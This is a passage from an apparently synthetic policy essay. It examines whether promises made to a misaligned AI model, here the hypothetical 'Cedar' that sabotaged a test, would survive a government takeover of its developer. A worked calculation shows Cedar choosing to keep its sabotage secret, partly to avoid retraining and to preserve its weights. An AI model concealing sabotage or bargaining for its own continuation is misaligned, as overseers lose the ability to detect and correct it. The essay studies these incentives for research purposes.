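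An outside trustee would protect the money better. If Northfield had already given the $10 million to a foundation, the company's creditors could not normally reach it, unless a court found that Northfield had made the gift when it could not pay its debts. The foundation would need a human with the right to enforce its purpose. Similarly, American law already lets people leave money in trust for the care of a pet.

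A trust also counts as a person under section 18, so if the foundation owned a copy of Cedar's weights, it could claim compensation when the commission took them, although the model it was meant to benefit could not. But the foundation would still lose the weights, and if it had been set up to preserve Cedar, the price of an obsolete model would be a poor substitute.

The trustees might also be unable to spend the $10 million as they had promised. If Cedar had asked for a donation to an animal charity, they could make it, provided they could still establish that Cedar had earned the money. If Cedar had asked for computing time to think about its own values, they would need its weights, which the commission would control. If Northfield had paid the foundation in shares, the shares might now be worth very little.

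Stastny and colleagues suggest that the United States might not be the best place for such a foundation. Moving it to Switzerland would make the money harder for Congress to reach. But the rules that would end most of Northfield's research with the Swiss institute would also keep Cedar's weights, and probably its records, from Swiss trustees.

Models may anticipate some of these problems. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, an AI could reasonably fear that people would take back its money, including assets in a trust fund or shares in an AI company. The essay favours payments that happen soon, that the AI can verify and that nobody can reverse. An immediate donation to charity would meet all three conditions.

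The disadvantage is that the developer also can no longer withhold payment. This matters little if the model has sold something people can check at once, such as a demonstration of how it sabotaged a test, but much more if it has promised to behave well for years.

### Why a government might keep the promises

The 1946 Act let many existing arrangements continue, including production contracts and the Manhattan Project staff's access to secrets. Northfield's employees might likewise keep looking after Cedar as a contractor's staff, and they could tell the commission what the company had promised.

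A federal archive might also outlast any AI company. The University of California's contract to run Los Alamos lasted more than twenty years longer than the Atomic Energy Commission. Anthropic has firmly committed to preserving weights only for as long as it exists, and companies in its industry may fail or merge. A government vault is one of the more plausible ways to preserve the weights after Anthropic is gone, because storage is cheap and a commission would have reason to keep old models for research.

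Governments can also promise things that companies cannot. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* acknowledges that a developer has no authority to commit future governments to giving an AI money or legal rights. Congress could create a fund for models by law and give its trustees the right to sue. A later Congress could repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

This is a good argument for a statute that expressly covers such promises, but a weaker one for copying the 1946 Act, because the Commission continued contracts only where it thought this necessary. General Electric could bargain over its terms because the government needed somebody to run Hanford. Cedar had something to bargain with only until it revealed the sabotage. After that, its position would be more like that of Fermi and his colleagues, who negotiated the price of their invention when the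 government was already using it.

Officials might also disapprove of the deal itself. One reader of the essay on barriers expected governments to take "an extremely grim view" of individuals who negotiate with AI systems they know to be misaligned. The writer replied that it would be better for governments to take over the human side of such negotiations. If both are right, a commission might cancel Northfield's deal and offer Cedar's successors one of its own.

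### What absorption does to a promise's reliability

A model that cares about a promise should consider the chance of a takeover as well as the developer's honesty. Suppose Northfield, if left alone, would keep its word with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the chance of absorption before the promise falls due is 0.2, and that the promise would then be kept with probability only 0.25. Its overall reliability is

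0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a takeover could change a model's decision even if the model thought it unlikely. Suppose Cedar valued the reward at 100 and expected to lose 80 by revealing its sabotage, perhaps because Northfield would retrain it. At a reliability of 0.9, the reward is worth 90 to Cedar, so it should accept the deal. At 0.77, the reward is worth 77, so Cedar should keep the sabotage secret. Northfield would then know less about a dangerous model because Congress might pass such a law.

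Northfield could respond by raising the reward to about 104. Stastny and colleagues accept that a bigger reward can make up for some doubt, but warn that a very large offer may itself be hard to believe. Raising the reward would also not work for a model that mainly wanted its weights to survive, because Northfield cannot offer more than full preservation.

Promises that take longer to fulfil are more exposed. If the chance of absorption is 2 per cent a year and the other figures stay the same, reliability falls as follows:

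| Time until the promise falls due | Chance of absorption by then | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 0.89 |
| 10 years | 18% | 0.78 |
| 30 years | 45% | 0.60 |

This is a reason to pay models quickly. Deals that hold the money in escrow until people can verify what a model did would be less reliable, as would promises to preserve weights indefinitely.

A takeover lowers reliability in this example only because the commission is less likely than Northfield to keep the promise. If the commission had to honour developers' existing promises to models, as Congress honoured prospectors' existing mining claims in 1946, the probability that it would keep the promise might rise from 0.25 to 0.95. The promise's overall reliability would then be 0.91, slightly higher than if there were no chance of a takeover.
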